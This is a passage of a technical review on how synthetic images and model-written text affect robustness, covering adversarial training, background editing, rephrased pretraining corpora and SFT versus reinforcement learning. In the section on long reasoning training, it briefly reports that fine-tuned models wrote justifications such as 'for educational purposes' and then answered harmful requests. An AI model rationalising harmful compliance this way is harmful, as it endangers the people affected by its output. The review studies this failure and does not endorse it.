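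Wu and colleagues also varied the share of generated pictures. Under a somewhat weaker attack, robust accuracy was 56.9% with real pictures only, 71.3% with an even mixture, 73.8% with 90% generated pictures and 73.6% with generated pictures only. Replacing all the real pictures therefore did almost no harm, unlike in most of the experiments with text-to-image models, probably because this generator was trained on CIFAR-10 itself and its output closely resembled the test pictures. The result for real pictures alone may also be unusually low, because the team trained on them for a long time and didn't stop when robustness began to fall.

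### How far adversarial training can go

More generated data will not solve the problem completely. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of many training runs:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of generated pictures. The other letters are constants, and B and E depend on the quality of the pictures. The loss cannot fall below E however large N and D become, and the fitted formula implies that robust accuracy levels off at around 90%. Reaching that level would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips. Based on the team's small study, people would also score only about 90%, because the attack changes some of these tiny pictures so much that the original label no longer fits.

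The gains also depend on the attack. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, added four million generated pictures to adversarial training on ImageNet. The training attack limited the change to each pixel, while a second attack, used only in testing, limited the total change across the picture:

| Network and training pictures | Attack used in training | Other attack |
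|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, real only | 51.6% | 53.3% |
| ViT-B/16, real plus generated | 54.9% | 50.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, real only | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B, real plus generated | 54.3% | 43.5% |

Training on generated images made ViT-B/16 more robust to the attack it had trained against but lowered its score under a second attack by 2.5 points. This drop is larger than the variation between runs, but it did not occur with ConvNeXt-B. Huang and colleagues reversed it by also training the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features, which raised the score under the second attack to 55.8%.

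Ordinary changes to a picture can differ from the training attack much more than this second attack does. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which small rotations and shifts fooled leading classifiers, and changing hue and saturation cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. These results show that a limit on pixel values leaves out many kinds of change, though they do not concern models trained on generated pictures.

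### Editing rare conditions into photographs

A developer who knows which group or condition is rare can use an image editor to produce more images of it. In *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) tested ALIA, an existing method that keeps the animal in a photograph and changes its surroundings. They used three image collections. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, the surroundings change between training and test. In Waterbirds, the background is misleading because most waterbirds in the training pictures appear over water and most landbirds over land. CUB, a collection of 200 bird species, has no such built-in shift.

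| Training | iWildCam | Waterbirds | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 75.0% | 62.2% | 70.8% |
| With CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another | 77.2% | 63.4% | 68.0% |
| With backgrounds edited by ALIA | 83.5% | 71.4% | 71.7% |
| With edited backgrounds and guidance | 84.4% | 80.7% | 72.0% |

Edited backgrounds raised scores by eight or nine points on the two tests where the background was the problem, but by only one point on CUB. This supports the view that wider coverage explains the gains, since simply having more pictures would probably have raised all three scores by similar amounts.

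The last row addresses a weakness of edited pictures, which is that a model can learn to rely on traces of the editing. Nagano and colleagues compared each picture with its original to find the edited areas, then penalised the model for using them:

loss = classification loss + α × ‖(1 − M) × gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the pixels‖²

M is 1 where the picture stayed nearly the same and 0 where the editor changed it, so the penalty applies only to edited pixels. The penalty added another nine points on Waterbirds, so edited backgrounds alone had left much of the model's dependence on background in place. The table gives only average accuracy, not accuracy on the rarest combinations, such as waterbirds on land.

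Other teams generate the rare objects. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Snel and colleagues that improved detection by inserting generated vehicles of rare types into aerial pictures. This works only if the generator can draw the rare object, and Stein and colleagues had difficulty generating multi-spectral camouflage.

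### Variations that nobody specified

In all of these experiments, a person or program chose which variations to include. Roberts and colleagues chose three types of lesion, and they acknowledge that their network can detect only conditions that resemble the generator's output. Adversarial training covers changes within ε, and ALIA covers new backgrounds. These choices would not help a pedestrian detector with a dirty lens unless someone had included dirt among the variations.

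Hofmeijer and colleagues reach the same conclusion about object detection, where a model locates objects as well as naming them. Widening the training data does not guarantee that it covers every condition the model will be used in, because developers can't anticipate them all. Simulated test scenes can reveal some gaps, since a developer can change the weather or lighting while holding everything else fixed, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation.

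The move from synthetic to real pictures is itself a distribution shift. A detector trained on simulated scenes in every kind of weather may still fail because real cameras, textures and backgrounds differ from simulated ones. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies found greater variation in synthetic pictures more effective than greater realism. They describe a method called PASTA, which randomly varies the fine detail in synthetic pictures because it tends to be more uniform than in photographs. PASTA made detectors trained on synthetic pictures considerably better on real ones. This result is consistent with the weakness to blur and noise found in models trained only on generated images.

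Adding even a few real pictures often helps substantially, and researchers do not fully understand why. Real pictures may reduce the reliance on artefacts that Stein and colleagues suspected. Hofmeijer and colleagues also cite Ljungqvist and colleagues, who found that detectors trained on real and on synthetic pictures differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. If so, a few real pictures might be enough to correct how a model combines features it learned from synthetic data.

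## Experiments with language models pretrained on generated text

In several large experiments, language models learned faster from a mixture of web text and rephrased text than from web text alone. Textbook-style text has usually given weaker results. Most of this evidence consists of average loss or average benchmark scores. Researchers have rarely tested models on the inputs where narrow training data would probably do the most harm, such as questions about obscure people or text in dialect.

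### More than a thousand models

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of text. Their web text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, used pages from the same source to produce three kinds of generated text:

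- Wikipedia-style rephrasing, in which it rewrote a page in clear, well-structured English;
- question-and-answer rephrasing, in which it turned a page into a list of questions with answers;
- textbook chapters, for which it wrote an outline of a ten-chapter book from a page, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone.

Each model was trained on web text, one kind of generated text, or a mixture of the two. Within each comparison, the models had the same size, settings and amount of training text.

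The researchers measured loss on WikiText-103 and on 14 domains of The Pile, which includes court opinions, patents, medical abstracts, film subtitles and old books. Much of this text differs from both typical web pages and generated textbooks, so the test partly measures performance under distribution shift, although one of the domains is itself web text. The main results are averages, so a gain on Wikipedia articles could hide a loss on subtitles.

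| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No faster |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets |
| Textbook chapters only | Clearly higher loss, in many domains |
| Two thirds textbook, one third web | Higher loss |
| One third textbook, two thirds web | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

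Kang and colleagues think the textbook results largely fit predictions of model collapse, although each model trained on generated text only once. They found no such decline with rephrased text.

### The scaling formula

The speed-up in the table comes from curves that the researchers fitted to the losses. For models with one billion parameters, they used the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted for adversarial training, without its separate term for model size:

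loss = B/Dᵝ + E

Here D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that more data cannot remove. The team fitted B, β and E for each mixture using runs of up to 100 billion tokens. The fitted curves predicted the losses at 200 billion tokens with an average error of 0.41%.

A modest difference in loss can correspond to a large saving in data. If β were 0.3, halving B/Dᵝ would take about ten times as much text, because 2^(1/0.3) is about 10. A mixture that halves this part of the loss then does the work of ten times as much web text. (The value 0.3 is only an illustration.)

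Predictions far beyond the tested range are less reliable. A version of the formula that also includes model size gave nearly every dataset with generated text a lower E than web text alone, including textbook chapters alone, which did worse than web text in the actual runs. Another set of curves, for models of different sizes trained on 50 billion tokens, implied that rephrased text alone would fall behind web text as models grew. Neither projection is strong evidence about today's largest models.

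### Why the closest corpus was not the best

Kang and colleagues counted how often each token occurred in the training and test texts to find out whether generated text covered less vocabulary. Common Crawl covered the most, and generated text covered slightly less. No training corpus covered everything in the tests, and models had a high loss on tokens that were common in the tests but rare in training. Some of these were Danish or Turkish word fragments. Others were layout tokens, such as a full stop followed by a blank line, which was rare in the Common Crawl text.

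The researchers also compared token frequencies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) ÷ q(w))

Here p(w) is the share of token w in the test text and q(w) is its share in the training text. A token that makes up 1% of the test text but only 0.1% of the training text adds 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.023, to the divergence. Common Crawl had the lowest divergence from the test text, but models trained on mixtures that included rephrased text had a lower loss.

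One reason is that token counts ignore word order. Shuffling every word in Common Crawl would leave its divergence unchanged but make it almost useless for training. Unfiltered web pages also contain a lot of poorly written or broken text, which a rewrite can clean up. Kang and colleagues suggested a trade-off between diversity and quality but did not test it directly. Mixtures may also have done well because different corpora have different gaps.

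### Rewriting a page and inventing a chapter

In one of the study's examples, a Wikipedia-style rewrite of a shop page for a Porsche 911 intercooler keeps the model years, the two finishes and the claim of 35% more cooling area than rival parts. In another, the generator turned a text about the Baltimore Orioles' spring training into a textbook outline, with chapters on topics such as injuries and the team's future. It then wrote the chapters without access to the original text, so any detail missing from the outline had to come from its training data or be made up.

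Information theory sets a limit on how much of the page can survive this process. Mutual information, I, measures how much one text reveals about another. For a chapter written from the outline alone:

I(page; chapter) ≤ I(page; outline)

A short outline contains few of the details that distinguish one page from another. The generator fills in the rest with what it usually writes about baseball, so its chapters will tend to resemble one another more than the original pages did. When it rewrites a page, its input includes all the details, although it may still drop or garble some. In the question-and-answer version of the Porsche page, for instance, the question is about the cooling area of the original part, but the answer gives a figure for the replacement.

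Kang and colleagues' experiment does not prove that lost variety caused the poor textbook results, because the textbook chapters also differed from the rewrites in accuracy and style. The chapters came from one fairly weak generator, and the team tried larger generators only for rephrasing.

Other evidence suggests a smaller gap. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Dorna and colleagues at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, compared simple summaries of web pages with Cosmopedia, a public collection of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of it web text. Average accuracy on 14 benchmarks was 46.7% with summaries and 47.1% with Cosmopedia, compared with 45.5% when the model saw the same web text twice. Cosmopedia required a much larger generator and a curated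 list of topics, so developers could get almost the same result more cheaply by summarising web pages.

The benefit of Cosmopedia levelled off in longer runs. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's uniform style, but repetition is another possible cause. Cosmopedia contains only about 27 billion tokens, and the longest run needed 400 billion, so the model must have seen each document about 15 times.

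Rewriting cannot add subjects that the source documents lack. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias, describes models trained entirely on text generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few smaller sources. A 600-million-parameter model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on human-written Wikipedia text or educational PDFs. However, the generated text contained many questions, answers and examples of reasoning, and the other models were trained on those formats only in a short extra stage. The Pleias models did much worse than a similar-sized model from another developer on some tests of broad web knowledge, which the team attributes to the limited set of sources.

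Rewriting the same page also helps only up to a point. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), adding up to 32 rewrites of each document lowered a small model's loss on real text from 3.55 to 3.41, where the improvement seemed to level off. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) updated their rewriting model whenever the model in training stopped improving. They rewarded the rewriting model for staying faithful to the source and for writing text the model in training had not yet learned. This gave 3.4 to 5.2 times the benefit of repeating the original pages, measured in equivalent fresh web text.

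The training data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, includes about 10 trillion generated tokens. Its developers call diversity their main constraint, because generated text at that scale easily repeats a few patterns. To keep the text varied, they supply the generator with source documents retrieved from a collection of 994 million, and they check diversity by measuring how well the output compresses.

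### Which prompts and generators worked

Maini and colleagues' own method, BeyondWeb, rewrites good web pages in many formats and styles. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 180 billion tokens, 60% lightly filtered web text and 40% generated text. Average accuracy was 63.7% when the generated text came from BeyondWeb. It was 61.1% with generated text from Nemotron-CC, a collection Nvidia made with several prompts, and 56.6% with web text alone. BeyondWeb was best or joint best on 13 of the 14 tasks. But the paper describes the prompts only in general terms. BeyondWeb also started from better web pages than some of its competitors, so its lead does not come from rewriting alone.

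At Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, varied one choice at a time and published their prompts. They generated over a trillion tokens in total. In the standard experiment, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them original web text from FineWeb-HQ, a set of pages that a classifier had rated as educational. The other half was the same kind of text rewritten by a small version of Google's Gemma 3. The scores below are averages over 12 benchmarks:

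| Instruction to the generator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Write a mathematical word problem with a solution | 15.31 |
| Make a table and a question about it | 14.83 |
| Write varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Write a list of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Write a tutorial | 14.30 |
| Continue the text | 13.73 |
| Rewrite in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Summarise | 13.01 |
| Extract knowledge as textbook-like passages | 11.81 |
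| No rewriting, FineWeb-HQ only | 11.82 |
| No rewriting, DCLM (another filtered web collection) | 13.77 |

Niklaus and colleagues mainly compare their results with DCLM, which scores higher than the text generated with several of the prompts. FineWeb-HQ is the fairer baseline for the effect of rewriting, since it is the source of the rewritten text, and all but one of the prompts produced text that scored higher than it. Scores varied by up to about half a point between training runs, so the smallest differences in the table could be due to this variation.

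Large generators had little advantage. With the mathematics prompt, the one-billion-parameter Gemma model produced better training text (15.31) than the 27-billion-parameter version (14.76). Only a complicated prompt that required planning clearly benefited from a somewhat larger model. Maini and colleagues found small gains beyond three billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that an eight-billion-parameter generator was better than one with three billion, but that 70 billion brought no further improvement. Rewriting requires much less knowledge than writing a textbook from scratch, which probably explains why small models do it well.

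The choice between small generators mattered more. On average over four prompts, models trained on text from SmolLM2 scored 16.55, and those trained on text from Qwen 3, which is the same size, scored 14.49. With the mathematics prompt, Qwen 3 always included both a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had a complete solution. But in a sample of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with "Problem:", whereas SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues call this repetition "template collapse" and conclude that variety mattered more than following the format. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it specifically to rewrite text, which may also explain part of its advantage.

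### Source texts and mixing ratios

The quality of the pages to be rewritten mattered less than one might expect, as long as the rest of the training text was good. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, adding rewritten good pages to good web text gave an accuracy of 49.2%, adding rewritten poor pages gave 48.6%, and adding poor pages without rewriting them gave 45.6%. In the Hugging Face study, an equal mixture of good web text and rewritten poor pages scored 12.99, higher than good web text alone (11.82). The score fell to 9.63 when the unrewritten half was also poor.

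Replacing all the web text with generated text usually led to lower scores than replacing half of it. With tutorials, for example, the score was 12.32 for generated text alone and 14.30 for the mixture. The mathematics prompt was an exception, with almost equal scores of 15.20 and 15.31.

The studies disagree about the best share of generated text. Kang and colleagues trained about 400 models with ten shares and recommend around 30% rephrased text. They tested no share between 20% and 50%, so the 30% figure is approximate. For textbook chapters, they found that the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. Niklaus and colleagues tried shares from 10% to 90% and got the best results between 60% and 80%.

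The two teams used different web text, prompts and generators, but the choice of test may matter most. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicted many kinds of text, while Niklaus and colleagues measured how well it answered benchmark questions. Text full of questions and worked solutions prepares a model for such benchmarks, so a high share of it can raise the score even if the model gets worse at predicting other text. A developer concerned about robustness should therefore be cautious about adopting the higher share.

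### Gains on some tasks and losses on others

Niklaus and colleagues also warn that higher scores on their benchmarks may partly reflect a familiar format, not only better general training. Compared with DCLM, the table prompt raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.72 points, but lowered it from 9.25 to 7.66 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a description. The new prompts also did worse than DCLM on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Adding original web text recovered some of this ability, presumably because it contains more ordinary, unstructured language.

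BeyondWeb raised scores on both of these tests compared with web text alone. Its baseline was easier to beat because it was lightly filtered, so the two results are compatible. Neither study compares ordinary and shifted versions of the same task or reports effective robustness. Kang and colleagues' 15 test sets could support a comparison like the one in *LLMs on the Line*, for example between loss on web pages and loss on court opinions.

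### Rare facts

*AFCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the technology company Tencent, reports the most direct test of rare topics. The researchers continued the pretraining of two existing models on text generated from Wikipedia. They compared their own method, AFCS, with Nemotron-CC's prompts and with WRAP, an earlier method that rewrites passages in several styles. AFCS extracts individual facts from an article, then prompts the generator to include a specific fact in each new text.

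A language model judged whether facts from the articles still appeared in the generated text. WRAP kept 73.0% of them, Nemotron-CC 77.0% and AFCS 85.1%. Losses were greater in articles with at least 100 facts, where WRAP kept 61.2% and AFCS 82.5%. Ordinary rewriting preserved an article's subject better than its details, and tended to omit minor people and places, table rows and exact dates.

The team then tested the models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and grouped the results by the monthly page views of the subject:

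| Model and monthly page views | Before | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, under 100 | 25.1% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 38.2% |
| 7 billion, 100 to 1,000 | 11.6% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 20.6% |
| 7 billion, 1,000 to 10,000 | 19.6% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 26.1% |
| 7 billion, over 10,000 | 50.6% | 48.7% | 51.1% | 49.9% |
| 32 billion parameters, under 100 | 28.6% | 32.6% | 34.2% | 40.3% |
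| 32 billion, over 10,000 | 56.7% | 59.1% | 59.3% | 58.1% |

AFCS had a clear advantage on obscure subjects and almost none on popular ones, so an average over all questions would understate how much the rewriting method matters for rare topics. In another experiment, the researchers kept the amount of training the same but used only half of the extracted facts. Overall accuracy on PopQA fell from 27.0% to 24.8%, which supports the view that missing facts, and not just the style of the text, affect what a model learns.

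Ordinary rewriting was not consistently worse than the original text. The smaller model scored 25.2% on PopQA overall after training on the unaltered Wikipedia articles, compared with 25.7% for WRAP and 26.4% for Nemotron-CC. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, it scored 28.3% with the original articles and 27.1% and 27.4% with the two rewriting methods. Wang and colleagues do not break down the results for the original articles by page views, so it is unclear whether ordinary rewriting harms rare facts in particular.

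### New formats, dialects and misspellings

*Facts in Stats* (2025) trained small models in an artificial setting on facts embedded in various templates, then asked for the same facts in templates where they had not appeared. More diverse training data gave better results only if training lasted long enough. With less training, a medium level of diversity was best. When a model had been trained on data with little diversity, retraining only its final layer on diverse data did not fix its poor performance on new templates. If larger models behave the same way, a developer may not be able to correct narrow pretraining with a small adjustment at the end.

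Changes in the wording of instructions also affect large models. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) reports that the accuracy of early Nemotron models varied by up to 15 percentage points when Nvidia's developers phrased the instructions for identical questions differently. After they added generated variations of the instructions to later training, this variation roughly halved. The result concerns training on tasks after pretraining, but it shows that generated data can reduce brittleness when developers use it to vary the features that models are too sensitive to.

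The evidence on dialect and informal language covers the rewritten text but not models trained on it. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models from three providers rewrote personal stories, using fewer first-person pronouns and making the stories read more like formal documents. Transcripts of spoken history changed most, and informal stories from Reddit changed more than stories that were already fairly formal. Telling the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes by only about a third. A developer who replaces web pages with such rewrites removes from the training data much of the informal language that users will later send the model.

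The comparisons of web and rephrased text described here also did not test how models handle misspelled questions. Wikipedia-style rewriting corrects spelling, so a model trained only on such text might handle mistakes badly, much as image models trained on clean generated pictures handle blur badly. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) deals with noise in the training text, not errors in users' questions. Niklaus and colleagues used only standard English benchmarks, but they have released their prompts and generated text, so other researchers could train models on the same mixtures and test them on misspelled or dialect versions of the benchmark questions.

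## Experiments with fine-tuning on model-written text

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a language model on a much smaller set of questions and answers, and models now write many of those answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce fixed answers, which often come from another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Early experiments suggested that SFT makes models brittle and reinforcement learning does not, but later ones traced much of the difference to the training data.

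### A shortcut based on shared words

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested whether training on model-written examples strengthens a shortcut that a model already uses. They used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two statements and labels the second "follows", "contradicts" or "neither". Models often learn to answer "follows" whenever the second statement reuses the words of the first. This usually works, but it fails when, for example, the first statement is "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" and the second is "The lawyer thanked the judge".

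HANS, a test that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, detects three related shortcuts in which a model assumes that one statement implies another because they share wording. In some pairs, the second statement only reuses words from the first. In others, it repeats an unbroken run of them or a complete clause. For example, "If the judge slept, the lawyer left" contains the clause "the judge slept" but does not imply it. A model that relies on these shortcuts can do badly on HANS even if it does well on ordinary tests.

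Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, to classify pairs from MultiNLI, a large collection of human-written examples. They fine-tuned a second copy to write new pairs for a given label. It produced 1,819,813 usable pairs, which they did not filter for quality. They then trained the classifier further and varied three things:

- **Starting point:** the classifier had already learned from 0, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 or 391,722 human-written examples.
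- **Amount of further training data:** 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 examples, with equal numbers of each label.
- **Kind of data:** human-written pairs, randomly chosen generated pairs, or a deliberately biased selection of generated pairs. In the biased selection, every "follows" pair had complete word overlap and no other pair did.

On the ordinary MultiNLI test, generated data improved the weaker classifiers about as much as human-written data did, if there was enough of it. Neither kind helped the well-trained classifiers much.

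The researchers had expected generated data to lower the HANS score while the ordinary score rose. This happened only with the 20,000-example starting point. With the largest starting point, the HANS score also fell considerably, but not steadily. In most settings, human-written data raised the HANS score more, or lowered it less, than generated data did, though the gap was smaller than the researchers expected.

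The biased selection gave the worst results in almost every test. On the HANS pairs where all the words overlap but the second statement does not follow, it drove accuracy towards zero. Generated data can therefore make a classifier brittle in the way the researchers predicted, if it contains a strong enough bias. Their counts of pairs with complete overlap suggest why the random selection did much less damage:

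| Label | Human-written pairs with complete overlap | Generated pairs with complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Follows | 2,139 of 130,541 (1.64%) | 24,360 of 631,992 (3.85%) |
| Neither | 69 of 130,573 (0.05%) | 690 of 562,822 (0.12%) |
| Contradicts | 172 of 130,608 (0.13%) | 1,504 of 624,999 (0.24%) |

Complete overlap was about twice as common in the generated data as in the human-written data, which may mean the generated data was less diverse. But it was more common under every label, so it was hardly a better clue to the answer. Among pairs with complete overlap, 89.9% of the human-written ones and 91.7% of the generated ones had the label "follows". In the biased selection, all such pairs had that label, and they made up a third of the training examples instead of about 1.4%.

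The experiment covers one model, one task and a family of shortcuts for which a test already existed. The comparison is also uneven, because the generator had learned from the full human-written collection. A classifier that started with 5,000 human-written examples therefore benefited indirectly from the rest of the collection through the generated pairs. The classifier that started with all 391,722 examples had already seen everything in the human-written sets, while the generated pairs were new to it. Zhang and Pavlick did not test mixtures of human-written and generated data, which developers often use.

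### Distilled answers and altered problems

Gudibande and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model trained on a stronger model's text can imitate that model's style without gaining its ability. According to Zhang and Pavlick's summary, Jie Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that the uniform format of generated data can cause overfitting and make a model worse at following instructions.

Distillation now often uses long worked solutions from reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on training data for such models, tested distilled models on several versions of a simple word problem with the same structure. A robust model should score about the same on all of them. Every distilled model's score varied strongly between versions, although these models did much better overall than earlier language models, including far larger ones.

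Other tests alter mathematics problems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which changing only the numbers clearly lowered reasoning models' scores, possibly because the models had memorised problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered competition problems in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while some open-weight models dropped to zero on certain alterations. This difference can't be confidently attributed to distillation, because Claude 4.6 Opus, which is not open-weight, lost 52%, and the models differ in far more than their training data.

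Fine-tuning can reduce this kind of brittleness if the training examples include altered ones. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) trained models to check mathematical solutions step by step, including some that the researchers had altered. On altered solutions, GPT-OSS 20B improved from 54.1% to 76.9% on one measure and from 24.1% to 59.0% on another. How much another model's explanations helped seemed to depend on the model being trained.

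### Short training and long training

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) reports a controlled comparison in which distillation appeared to harm a model's performance outside the subject it was trained on. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned from solutions that the larger Qwen3-32B had written and that reached the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct answers.

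| Average score on four tests | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and programming | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning in the second row, but its four scores average 51.0.)

The drop in the third row includes a fall from 69.2 to 42.3 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The distilled solutions all matched the answer key, so wrong answers cannot explain the drop.

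Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that much of this damage can be temporary. They used the same starting model and teacher, with about 20,000 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, their model was also better at mathematics and worse at following instructions. But after eight passes, instruction following had risen from its original 64.2% to 68.9%, programming from 37.5% to 55.1%, and graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%.

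Early in training, the model wrote very long answers and kept exploring unproductive approaches. Its answers later became shorter and more accurate. Repetition seems to have mattered more than the number of examples. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples produced a score of 61.7% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 48.0% for one pass through 20,000.

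The two studies also tested their models differently. On HaluEval, a test of truthfulness, the same untrained model scored 35.7 in one study and 54.7 in the other. So although training length probably explains much of the disagreement, it may not explain all of it.

Longer training did not help every model. Weaker models tended to copy the length of the solutions with little or no gain, even in mathematics, which resembles the earlier finding that models can imitate style without gaining ability. Training on long reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They wrote justifications such as "for educational purposes" in their reasoning and then gave the harmful answer. A developer who tested only reasoning ability would miss this loss of robustness to misuse.

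### Changed rules and fixed prompts

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) popularized the claim that reinforcement learning is more robust. They trained a Llama model on a card game, where it had to combine four numbers to make 24, and a navigation task, where it had to follow directions through city streets.

The researchers then changed the rules or the pictures for the tests. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The visual tests replaced black cards with red ones, and New York streets with streets in other cities.

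| Shifted test | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as pictures, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from pictures, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as pictures, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation from pictures, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

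Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning used equal computation in the tests with new rules. Reinforcement learning did better in every comparison, but it depended on earlier SFT. Without any SFT, the model gave long, disorganised replies that earned no useful reward. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rules. The reinforcement-learning setup also let the model revise its answers after feedback from a checker. In the text card game, training with ten rounds of feedback improved the score under the new rules by 5.99 points, while training with one round improved it by only 0.48.

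Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, proposed a simpler explanation for the failure of SFT. If every training prompt gives the same instructions, a model can ignore them and still get every answer right. The researchers tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained the model to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then gave it prompts that assigned numbers to the moves.

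It failed completely under the new instructions. The researchers then kept those instructions but scored the answers by the old rules, and the model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instructions. To prevent this, they replaced the names of the four moves with random words in each training example. The table gives success rates for a Qwen model:

| Training | Usual names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Larger grid with two boxes |
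|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves, fixed names | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on moves, random names | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 9% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, fixed names | 100% | 73% | 80% | 22% | 28% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, random names | 100% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 76% | 69% | 55% | 10% |

A search program supplied the moves, and another language model wrote the reasoning. The researchers then removed wrong answers from that reasoning. Using random names fixed the problem with new instructions but not the one with harder puzzles, where worked reasoning helped. A developer would therefore need to know whether to expect new instructions or harder puzzles.

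The study covers only two games, and its reinforcement-learning baseline may have been weak. A Llama model trained with reinforcement learning scored only 43% on the ordinary puzzles, compared with 99% after SFT with reasoning and random names. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the ordinary and shifted tests, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. Neither problem is likely to explain a rise from 0% to 84% or more.

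### Why a model's own answers change it less

Reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, the model's own current answers. Suppose a model solves a question by method A 60% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 20%. If a developer samples its answers and keeps the correct ones, 75% of them will use A and 25% will use B. Another model might always use B. Both sets of answers are correct, but they differ greatly in how far they would move the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of each set from the model's original behaviour measures this:

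own answers: 0.75 × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.6) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.22

other model's answers: 1 × ln(1 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 1.61

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that keeping only a model's own correct answers gives the fully correct distribution closest to the original one by this measure. Under certain conditions, reinforcement learning also converges to the closest correct solution the model can represent.

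To test whether staying close preserves other skills, they then trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and measured its performance on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached similar scores only by losing older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

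The best predictor of forgetting was the divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on inputs from the new task:

average over new-task inputs of KL(original model ‖ fine-tuned model)

This predictor explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with handwritten digits, and 71% in the language models. In the digit experiment, measures of how much the model's internal numbers had changed explained at most 58%. The predictor measures divergence in the opposite direction from the one used in the proof, so the proof supports the general idea but does not establish this particular relationship.

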